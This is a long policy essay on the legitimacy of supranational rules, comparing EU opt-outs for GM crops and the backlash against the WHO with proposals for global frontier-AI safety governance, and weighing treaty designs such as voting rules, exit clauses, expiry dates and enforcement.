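The backlash against GM crops achieved a lot. It did not depend on an anti-EU party, because national governments did most of the resisting. They ignored the EU rule for years and then had it changed. Whether the EU lost any public legitimacy as a result is unknown, since Eurobarometer surveys measured opinions of GM food and not of the EU's right to approve it.

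Some critics thought the 2015 directive conceded too much. IFLScience reports fears that it would end investment in European plant biotechnology and set a bad precedent, and the law firm CMS Law-Now (2015) reported concern about a complex patchwork of laws. The Italian farmer Giorgio Fidenato took the argument to court after officials fined him and ordered him to destroy his MON810 maize. He had already won a case in 2017, when the Court of Justice held that Italy could not impose an emergency ban without evidence of a serious risk.

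He lost this time, when the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the opt-out procedure in February 2026 (*Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of genetically modified*, 2026). The judges held that a planting ban does not restrict the free movement of goods, because people can still import and buy the maize, and that Italy needed no justification because the company had not objected. The reasoning on trade is sound, but the company lost little by staying silent, while the farmer who wanted to plant the crop had no say. Geraci, in *The Regionalisation of the EU Single Food Market*, sees a move from a "science-centric" model to one in which countries may refuse the crops for political, social or economic reasons.

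The settlement only partly weakened the role of science. EFSA still assesses every crop for the whole EU, and no government may use the directive to overrule it on risk. But a finding of safety no longer decides whether a country has to accept the crop. Science could never have decided that, and nine governments were already acting as if a finding of safety did not oblige them to accept a crop.

The same solution failed for food and feed. In April 2015 the Commission proposed letting countries ban the use of GM food and feed that the EU had approved. Parliament rejected the proposal that October, and Greenpeace later described it as stuck in the Council and unlikely ever to become law. The technology and most of the opponents were the same, but feed, unlike fields, crosses borders. A country that banned GM soya would have had to pay about €40 a tonne more for the alternative, and up to €100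 more for quick delivery, while still importing meat from animals fed on GM soya in neighbouring countries. To make the ban effective, it would have had to stop the meat too, which would have broken up the single market. Feed also matters far more to farmers than GM maize ever did, which would have made any ban harder to agree.

EU countries can make different choices about planting GM crops because the effects are mostly local. Austria's ban doesn't stop Spanish farmers from growing and selling their maize, and Spanish maize doesn't affect Austrian fields. Pollen can drift between neighbouring countries, but since 2017 countries that grow GM crops have had to take measures at their borders to prevent this. In general, opting out works when one country's choice does little harm to the others. Most of Denmark's opt-outs meet this condition. For example, the euro works without the krone. Opting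 out of refugee quotas does not meet it, because every person one country refuses has to go somewhere else. Nor would opting out of safety rules for AI systems whose accidents could cross borders.

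## Would global AI safety rules face the same resistance?

Opt-outs suit GM crops better than frontier AI, because AI safety rules would have to cover every country that builds such systems. The EU can make rules only for its own market, and as of December 2026, no global body can order a company or a government to do anything about frontier AI. Several governments and the United Nations want to change that. The World Health Organization (WHO), a global body run largely by experts, has faced a backlash and is the best available guide to how people might react.

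### What exists and what is proposed

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can impose rules. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel to one "non-prescriptive" summary report a year and the Dialogue to two days of talks, and excludes military AI from the scope of both. The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online.

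Even so, the United States objected to the panel on sovereignty grounds. The Assembly had created it without a vote, but in February 2026 the American delegate demanded one on the list of members and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The UN records 117 votes in favour, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine objected only to the expert whom Russia had nominated. The Inquirer reports that the Americans also said they would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. They also said that the selection had not been transparent. Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

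Other governments want something stronger. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability levels. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Kenya and Singapore but nobody from the United States or China (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

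On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN chief Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He would let national approaches differ, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), so the plan looks closer to coordinated national rules than to supranational ones.

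Companies have joined states in one agreement, the Paris Call of 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". National authorities set or recognise the safety standards, so states transfer no power to a supranational body. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). President Trump had made a separate agreement with leading executives in September, mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight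 of AI risks* (2026).

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 the US government announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, and in November Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, without giving details. A deal could cover most of the leading AI laboratories, but people in other countries would have no say in it.

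Binding global rules exist only in researchers' proposals. Many of these rely on the large amount of specialised hardware needed to train a frontier model, because inspectors can count hardware more easily than they can examine software. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising ways to check what developers are doing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, recommends a treaty requiring strict oversight of any training run above a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could pause projects that posed an unacceptable risk. Under another proposal, an international agency would certify countries instead of companies, and members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed certification.

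| Body or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Whom it could bind |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | At work since February 2026 | Nobody |
| Global Dialogue | First met in July 2026 | Nobody |
| Guterres's framework | Requested by November 2027 | Undecided |
| Paris Call | Signed | Nobody legally; signatories made promises |
| US–China talks | Dialogue announced | At most the two governments |
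| Treaty with a computing threshold | Researchers' proposal | Developers in the states that ratify it |
| Agency that certifies countries | Researchers' proposal | Its members, with trade pressure on others |

Most of these plans would not override a national majority the way the EU's refugee quotas did, because a state could decline to ratify them. The certification agency comes closest to doing so, because companies in a country that refused to join would still have to follow the rules or lose customers. People there would be affected by rules their country had not agreed to, much like the users in Ohio who received a European watermark.

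### How a global body would differ from the EU

An EU citizen who dislikes the AI Act can vote for different members of the European Parliament in 2029. No global parliament exists, so citizens could influence a global AI body only through their own governments. Moravcsik defends this kind of indirect control in the EU, where every member state holds competitive elections, although observers dispute how fair Hungary's have been. Indirect control gives much less influence to people who cannot vote out their government. That includes people in Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which all signed the September call, and in China, which no effective global body could leave out.

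There is also no obvious fair way to vote. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. If the EU's population rule applied worldwide, China and India, with about 35% of the world's people between them, could almost block a decision by themselves. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, has about 4%. An American government would be unlikely to accept either system.

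An AI superpower would probably ask for a veto or some other privilege. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, cite research by Johnson, who found that international organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say. They also quote the Norwegian politician Jonas Gahr Støre, who in 2010 called the G20, a forum of large economies, "a self-appointed group" without international legitimacy. Støre is now Norway's prime minister and signed the September call. Neither AI superpower signed it, so critics could describe the signatories as self-appointed too.

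The EU also depends less on any one member than a global AI body would. Other governments outvoted Hungary on refugee quotas, and the single market kept working. If a global body outvoted the United States or China, it would overrule a country that hosts many of the firms it was meant to control. Neither government would face public pressure to comply, since Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules and Americans had no clear preference.

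In the experiments on invented EU decisions, news of an EU-wide majority made even people with an exclusively national identity a little more accepting of the decisions. It is uncertain whether news of a worldwide majority would do the same. Most Europeans have used the EU's open borders or its currency, while few people have comparable experience of a global institution. Dellmuth and Tallberg argue that citizens rely on what politicians and other prominent people tell them about such bodies because they seldom deal with them directly. An AI agency would begin with no record, so people would have no old grievances against it, but they would also have none of the lasting goodwill that Easton describes. Whoever described the agency first would therefore have unusual influence.

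AI rules might also differ in how many people notice them. The largest AI services have more than a billion users each, so a rule that changed one of them could irritate people on every continent within a day. But many safety proposals would regulate training, which users don't see. A rule requiring an audit before a training run might stay as obscure as most EU product standards, at least until it delayed a model that people were waiting for or made one worse. Some users who noticed would probably blame the company, as Claude's users did over the watermark.

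Lundgren and Tallberg's findings also offer some support for a global body, since even the less popular designs for AI regulation scored above the middle of the scale. Many people therefore seem to only mildly prefer one regulator over another and would tolerate the alternative, though respondents were not told that other countries might overrule their own.

### What happened to the World Health Organization

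Nearly every country belongs to the WHO, which had 194 members at its peak. Health ministers and their officials meet once a year in the World Health Assembly, while a staff of doctors and other specialists does most of the work. The Assembly's power to adopt health regulations is unusually close to EU law-making, because the regulations bind every member that does not reject them within a set period. But the WHO cannot fine anyone or send inspectors into a country without its permission. Many governments closed their borders in early 2020 even though the WHO had advised against travel restrictions.

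After the pandemic, members negotiated two sets of rules. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks, and created an alert level called a "pandemic emergency". The second set was a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding instrument, according to the WHO. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Italy, Poland and Russia.

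By then politicians and broadcasters in several countries had campaigned against the treaty for about three years. Many said it would let the WHO impose lockdowns or compulsory vaccination. The drafts did not give the WHO this power, and negotiators eventually added a clause saying so. The campaign continued anyway, and in May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Biden to withdraw his support for both sets of rules.

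Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the country stopped taking part in the negotiations. In the order, he criticised the WHO's handling of Covid-19, its lack of independence from some members and the size of American payments. In July 2025 his government rejected the amended regulations, partly on grounds of sovereignty, and Italy rejected them too. The American withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and Argentina had announced that it would also leave. The United States had been the largest funder, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

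Most members stayed, and the amended regulations have applied to them since September 2025. But the Pandemic Agreement is not in force, because governments cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments developed from them. They missed the original deadline of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

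The remaining arguments have little to do with sovereignty. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September governments were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and to whom an advisory group should report. The underlying dispute is about distribution, because poorer countries want a reliable share of the products that companies develop from their samples. One of the agreement's negotiators has warned against further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

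A global AI agreement could stall in the same way. At the UN, China asked the scientific panel to treat help for less developed countries as a "core issue". The Barbados summit asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. A government without a frontier developer has little reason to accept common safety rules if it gets nothing in return.

### Was it the public that objected?

Opposition to the WHO came mostly from a minority. In Britain, about 156,000 people, roughly 0.3% of the electorate, signed a petition for a referendum on the treaty. A Pew survey in spring 2024 found that about six in ten Americans thought their country benefited from WHO membership, with Democrats about twice as likely as Republicans to think so. The United States therefore seems to have left against the wishes of most of its citizens, but broadly in line with those of the president's voters.

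Campaigning by politicians explains only part of this. Trump first tried to leave the WHO in 2020, so his 2024 voters could have expected him to try again. An elected government is entitled to leave international bodies, even if most of its voters were thinking about inflation. Republicans may have learned their dislike of the WHO from Trump, but many also resented months of lockdowns and school closures. The two influences began at almost the same time, so nobody can now separate them.

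The six steps of the backlash argument happened here, though the first barely did. The WHO had constrained governments very little, and national or local authorities had imposed the lockdowns. Some anger at national decisions seems to have shifted to the WHO, which had only given advice. In the mad cow crisis, by contrast, voters punished national politicians for a problem that the EU had also mishandled. Limited powers are evidently poor protection against a sovereignty campaign, as the American objection to the UN's AI panel also suggests.

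Rules on frontier AI should anger the public less than pandemic rules, because they would mostly restrict a few wealthy companies rather than where people may go or whether they must be vaccinated. Polls also find majorities in favour of AI safety rules. But the companies could pay for a far larger campaign against the rules than the WHO's critics did. The industry is currently divided. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed.

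Losing the United States would also hurt an AI body more than it hurt the WHO. The WHO can still track outbreaks in the great majority of countries, but a safety agency without American cooperation could not inspect many of the companies it was set up to inspect.

### When would a global AI body have the right to rule?

The WHO's troubles show what happens when some people stop believing in a body's authority, but not whether it had a right to that authority. Buchanan and Keohane think the simplest test of an international body's legitimacy, whether states have agreed to it, is too weak, because many governments do not represent their people and poor countries may sign because refusing would harm them too much. They also reject the view that only a global democracy could be legitimate, because nobody knows how to build one in the foreseeable future.

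Their own standard has several parts. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must also do reasonably well on three tests:

- Minimal moral acceptability: it does not seriously violate basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it does better than any alternative that people could realistically put in its place.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct roughly matches its own stated aims and procedures.

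Outsiders need enough reliable information to judge all this, and they must be able to challenge the institution's goals as well as its performance. Buchanan and Keohane treat the three tests as matters of degree, so an institution that does better on them has a stronger claim to legitimacy.

A global AI agency founded by the governments behind the September call could obtain the consent of many democracies. It would struggle to show comparative benefit, because it may achieve little if it cannot reach American or Chinese developers. An agreement between the United States and China might do a great deal of good, but no other democracy would have consented to it.

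The demand for information would be difficult to meet in either case. Some results of tests on whether a model can help build a weapon are themselves dangerous, and companies guard their methods. The Paris Call promises to publish only the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations. This is sensible, but the public would have to take the most important judgements on trust. The British delegate made a related point when he asked the UN panel's members to publish how they would write reports and handle disagreements.

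Political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal apply a stricter standard in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They observe that most writing on AI governance is about outcomes, such as avoiding harm, and neglects how decisions are made. They assume that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, meaning roughly that people subject to a body's authority have some equal say in it. They conclude that much of today's global AI governance falls short of this standard.

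A body's role also matters to them, because experts who carry out a task set by democratic institutions need less of a mandate than experts who choose the aims. On this view, the UN panel raises few problems because it only gives advice. An agency that could pause training would raise more, especially if its own staff decided how much risk was acceptable.

Buchanan and Keohane could accept a global body that does much good but cannot yet be democratic as the best that is feasible, as long as democratic states consent and outsiders can push for improvement. By Erman and Furendal's standard, such a body would still lack something essential, however useful it was. The advantage of their view is that it doesn't let governments treat a temporary arrangement as good enough forever. Its weakness is that people also have no say when there are no global rules. Guterres told the first Global Dialogue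 that companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Even people who have never used a chatbot could be harmed by an accident in another country's laboratory.

### Does preventing catastrophe justify unpopular rules?

Some people would reply that these standards are too demanding for an emergency. They would argue that an advanced AI system could cause enormous and irreversible harm, that a single careless developer might be enough to cause it, and that only rules that apply everywhere can prevent it. In their view, protecting people's lives is the first duty of any government, and people who die cannot vote for a better policy later, so a global body may impose the necessary rules even if most people dislike them.

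The first premise has serious support. According to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, the UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI could do catastrophic damage, either by itself or through misuse. Experts still disagree widely about how likely this is, and the argument is stronger if the probability is higher. The argument also resembles Majone's case for independent regulators, because politicians facing an election soon have little reason to accept burdens now for safety later.

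Even if the argument is right, the body would find it hard to prove that its rules worked. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and that global rules halve this to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 95% with the rules (0.995¹⁰) and 90% without them (0.99¹⁰), so a quiet decade would be weak evidence of their effect. People would see the delays and costs every year but not the lives saved, even if there were millions. Output legitimacy would be hard to earn, because it depends on results and the public would see few of them. Near misses would provide some evidence, which is one reason Guterres wants countries to share information about them.

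Emergency claims are also easy to stretch or abuse. The EU relied on them for both the refugee quotas and the Commission's hurried bills. The WHO offers a more favourable precedent. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it advised travellers to avoid places such as Toronto, although no rule clearly allowed this. The outbreak ended within months, and in 2005 member states agreed to make such powers permanent, formally allowing the WHO's director-general to declare emergencies and issue recommendations.

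The WHO fared less well in the next emergency. In 2009 it declared a swine flu pandemic that turned out to be fairly mild, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies. An outside review found no evidence of that, but the WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over, so outsiders couldn't check them for conflicts of interest at the time.

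An AI agency would face the same suspicion more often, because the danger it warned about might never have happened before. A system for monitoring large computers could also help a government watch its own citizens or hold back a competitor's industry. The American fear of authoritarian influence is therefore reasonable, although it seems misplaced when directed at a panel that only writes reports.

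The emergency argument is strongest for a narrow rule against a specific danger, adopted when there is no time for anything better. It gives much weaker support to a broad and lasting authority, because over several years there is time to ask people what they think. It also depends on governments enforcing a rule that their citizens dislike. A global body would have no police, and any major government could leave, as the United States left the WHO. A rule against catastrophe has to survive many quiet years in which it seems unnecessary, so it needs public support even if it would be justified without it.

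## Which design choices would make global AI safety rules last?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has lasted almost 40 years even though its benefits are hard to see, because much of its benefit is in preventing skin cancers. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. AI rules would lack some of its advantages, since a few firms made most of the chemicals and soon had substitutes to sell. But the treaty's unusual rules on voting, trade and payment may also have helped it last, as several treaties with different rules have collapsed or never come into force.

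### A narrow mandate

A body with a narrow mandate can act only against a defined danger, such as training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Governments give up less, and opponents have fewer powers to campaign against. The mandate can still widen over time. The Montreal Protocol started with eight chemicals and now covers about 100, because its members added more as the science improved and substitutes appeared.

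A narrow mandate doesn't guarantee public legitimacy, as the campaign against the WHO's modest powers showed. An international body also has to stay within its mandate. American governments of both parties accused the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, of inventing obligations that no country had agreed to, and eventually stopped it from working.

Narrow rules can also miss the danger as technology changes. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers. They limited the size of each cruiser but not the total tonnage, so they competed in building cruisers instead.

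The same problem arises in AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and requiring approval for those above 10²². But they estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third every year, so they would restrict research on such algorithms too. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. These additions close gaps, but together they extend the rules far beyond a few large companies.

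The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) is a partial model. Its members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a decision that binds all of them, but adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI agency could likewise lower its computing threshold by itself but need approval from national parliaments before regulating research.

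### Ratification by national parliaments

When a parliament ratifies a treaty, elected politicians vote on it in public, so opponents cannot say that only diplomats agreed to it. Ratification can take a long time. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

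The European Parliament consented to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the treaty in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows no other ratification among the 21 signatories. In October, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) still described the treaty as awaiting ratification.

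In the United States, a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Legis1, reporting on a Congressional Research Service paper, notes that presidents increasingly prefer executive agreements, which need no Senate vote. These are quicker to make and easier to undo. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, and the United States has since left, rejoined and left again. A bill introduced in January 2026 with 23 Republican co-sponsors would require the Senate's consent to enter or re-enter any climate agreement, according to AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026).

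However, a Senate vote to approve a treaty does not stop a later president from withdrawing from it. In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without another vote. A parliament that wanted its consent to last would also have to insist on a vote before withdrawal.

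Governments that ratify early may fear that their rivals never will. The Montreal Protocol therefore came into force only once the countries that had ratified it accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricts, according to a treaty record hosted by Qanoon. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on computing power. But if the threshold is too high, a few states can block the treaty by not ratifying it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, several of which have refused, and it is still not in force.

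### The voting rule

If every member has a veto, no government can be outvoted, but any one of them can block any decision. The WTO fills seats on its Appellate Body by consensus. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and by December 2019 only one member remained, two short of the number needed to hear an appeal. More than 100 countries have repeatedly asked to fill the vacancies, without success.

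The members of the Montreal Protocol also look for consensus first, but if that fails, they can tighten a limit with two-thirds of the votes cast, as long as this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Neither rich nor poor countries can then be outvoted as a group, though a single country can.

Governments in the Montreal Protocol have apparently never had to settle a disagreement by vote. In July 2026, the Ozone Secretariat warned that a dispute over one committee seat might force the first vote in the Protocol's history, and governments then reached agreement. The possibility of a vote probably helps, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to compromise. Requiring consensus can still hold up work. The disputed seat was on the committee that deals with non-compliance, which could not meet while the dispute lasted,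 according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026).

Voters do not seem attached to the national veto in principle. Hahm, Hilpert and König ran a conjoint experiment with about 13,000 people in 13 EU countries (*Institutional reform and public attitudes toward EU decision making*, 2019). Respondents chose between designs that differed in who proposes EU laws, who adopts them, how governments vote and who punishes states that disobey. In every country they preferred majority voting to unanimity. The most popular design won 66% support, the EU's existing system 54% and the least popular design 32%.

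However, nobody had told respondents that their own country would lose. People in the EU are also used to majority voting, and many of them might object to it in a body that included China.

### Opt-outs

Opt-outs work when one country's choice does little harm to others, which is true of GM crops but not of frontier AI. The Montreal Protocol allows no reservations, while the Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves much to each state.

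Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations from interviews and documents. The United States said it could accept binding duties only for public bodies and firms acting on their behalf, because existing American law gave the government little power over other firms. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position. The EU wanted to cover companies by default but gave way, because a broad treaty mattered more to it than a strict one and its own AI Act would apply anyway. Each state may either apply the treaty's duties to companies or address the risks they pose through other measures. Norway has chosen the duties, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU relies on the AI Act.

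The treaty lets each government decide how strictly to treat the companies that build frontier models. Negotiators made this concession largely so that the United States could sign. The United States signed on the first day, but more than two years later it has not ratified the treaty.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI agency with 60 members proposes to require its licence for the largest training runs. State A, which has 30% of the members' computing power, opposes the proposal, as do nine small states with 2% between them. The other 50 members, with 68%, are in favour. The double majority in the table requires two-thirds of the members (40) and two-thirds of the computing power.

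| Rule | Result | Governments outvoted | Computing power not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Licence rejected | None | 100% |
| Double majority, everyone complies | Licence adopted | 10 | 0% |
| Double majority, state A leaves | Licence adopted | 10 | 30% |
| Opt-out, all ten opponents use it | Licence adopted | None | 32% |

A small change to the threshold would change who has a veto. If the agency required approval from members with three-quarters of the computing power instead of two-thirds, state A could block the licence alone, because the other 59 members have only 70%.

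The uncovered share also understates the danger. If the largest training run takes 2% of the members' computing power, State A could carry out 15 such runs at once without a licence, and any one of them might cause an accident that crossed borders. The uncovered share could also grow. If firms in the 50 licensing states moved a tenth of their computing power to the states that had opted out, it would rise from 32% to about 39%.

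On these numbers, the double majority does better than the opt-out. Even if state A were as likely to leave as to comply, the uncovered share would average 15%. But if state A left, it might also stop reporting incidents and admitting inspectors, and its politicians could tell voters that 50 foreign governments had overruled them. With an opt-out, it would stay a member and might accept the licence later. Neither rule lets the agency license state A's developers without the state's consent, so the agency would need to win that consent before the vote.

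The nine small states matter much less, because even together they could manage only one of the largest runs. Letting them opt out would do little harm, provided that companies could not move there. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave developing countries that consumed little of the regulated chemicals ten extra years to comply. Its members also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, to discourage them from staying out.

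### Exit and safeguard clauses

An exit clause reassures governments that they can leave if they regret joining. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the terms of treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. Most deal instead with a state that wants to leave early.

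Governments seldom use withdrawal clauses. No country has left the treaty banning biological weapons, only North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only the United States has left the Paris Agreement. But one departure can end a treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty lapsed for all its members at the end of 1936 because Japan had given notice two years earlier, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was of no use once the United States left.

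Finke recommends that a state be able to leave an AI treaty with four months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its interests. Finke argues that a country outside the treaty might buy enough chips to catch up, and that members would need to be able to respond in time. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, roughly 70% had a longer notice period. Finke would omit the exit clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

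Scher and colleagues propose that a state give twelve months' notice before leaving and then lose its AI infrastructure. This would stop a government from leaving to race ahead only if the other members were prepared to act against it, because a government worried enough to leave would be unlikely to hand over its chips.

A safeguard clause lets a state depart from one rule for a limited time and stay in the treaty. How well it works depends largely on who decides whether a state may use it. When rich countries had to stop producing CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, in 1996, the members of the Montreal Protocol jointly allowed some production for essential uses, mainly asthma inhalers. The exemptions shrank as manufacturers found substitutes.

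World trade law has an exception for national security, and the United States has long maintained that each government may decide for itself when the exception applies. It relied on this exception for its 2018 steel tariffs. When WTO panels ruled against the tariffs in 2022, it appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked appointments to it. The rulings therefore never took effect. An AI agency could safely let its members approve one large run for medical research, under inspection. But if each government could exempt itself on security grounds, it would probably do so for the military systems its neighbours feared most.

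### Review and expiry dates

If a treaty has an expiry date, governments that dislike it can wait for it to lapse instead of leaving. Members also have to discuss regularly whether the treaty is still needed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended once by five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

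Repeated renewals are risky even if each one is likely to succeed. For example, if members had an 80% chance of renewing a five-year rule each time, the chance of it lasting 20 years, which takes three renewals, would be only about 51% (0.8³). Finke adds that developers who expect a limit to lapse can prepare for that day in advance, and that lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure.

Finke recommends that an agreement capping computing power last five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, including preparation against rogue AI and catastrophic misuse. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough. They would keep their restrictions until researchers had, among other things, a years-long record of solving AI safety problems.

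A treaty can instead stay in force unless its members vote to end it. The original Montreal Protocol, reproduced by LawReader, scheduled a cut in CFCs to half their earlier level. Cancelling the cut would have taken the votes of two-thirds of the countries voting, and those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of total consumption. With this default, governments still have to discuss the rule when they review it, but a few of them cannot end it by refusing to agree.

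### Who enforces the rules

National enforcement is more familiar to voters, and in some countries they prefer it. Hahm and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement over who should punish a state that fails to apply EU law. Respondents in Austria, Czechia, Denmark and Sweden preferred national courts. Those in the other nine countries preferred the EU's Court of Justice, including those in Hungary and Poland, whose governments were in open conflict with EU institutions at the time.

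National enforcement is weakest in the countries where it matters most, because a government that hosts a leading AI company has reasons to treat it leniently. Governments sometimes fail even to report on themselves. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted the new climate plans due that February, according to figures that Finke cites.

International enforcement avoids that conflict of interest but depends on the cooperation of powerful states. Nuclear power is regulated both nationally and internationally. National regulators license power stations, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. If they find a breach, the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, though any of its five permanent members can veto them. National licences and international inspections might also suit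 AI. Inspectors would need access to the AI chips themselves, at least until companies can build reliable monitoring into them.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that AI agents refuse instructions that would breach a designated treaty. Governments would still need a way to check that nobody had removed the restriction.

### Asking the public

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts and campaigners, debate over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's abortion ban, and in 2017, 64% of them voted to allow abortion without requiring a specific reason. In a referendum a year later, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly's vote evidently anticipated the referendum result, but this doesn't show that the assembly changed anyone's mind.

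In France, a citizens' assembly of 150 people drew up 149 proposals on climate policy in 2019 and 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" but dropped or weakened many. The assembly's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. If politicians ignore an assembly's proposals, people may be angrier than if nobody had asked them.

There is some evidence that participation helps global bodies too. Bernauer and Gampfer, cited by Dellmuth and colleagues, found that people considered global environmental governance more legitimate when civil society groups took part. But a public consultation made no significant difference in the experiments on invented EU decisions. An assembly on AI would probably do more to improve the rule, by revealing objections early, than to win over its opponents. In China and other authoritarian states, it would also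 be hard to hold an assembly where members could speak freely.

Publishing evidence of majority support may help global AI rules last. In survey experiments, opponents of an EU decision became slightly more willing to accept it when they heard that most people wanted it. Before each major rule, an AI agency could commission the same survey in every member state, using questions agreed on by supporters and critics. Finke notes that opinion data on limiting AI are currently sparse in most countries.

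The agency would also have to publish unwelcome poll results. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and a result like that would help anyone campaigning against a global body. But publishing results regularly would at least show the agency that support was falling before a party began to campaign on it.

### Paying those who bear the costs

Poorer countries had little reason to give up cheap chemicals to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund to pay for replacing those chemicals, and China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards. Governments decide how much to add to the fund every three years, after a panel of experts estimates how much is needed. IISD reports that in 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount up to then. The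 estimates for 2027 to 2029 range from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion.

In July 2026 the fund approved about $111 million for projects in 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). A government that left the Protocol would lose this support, so the payments also discourage exit.

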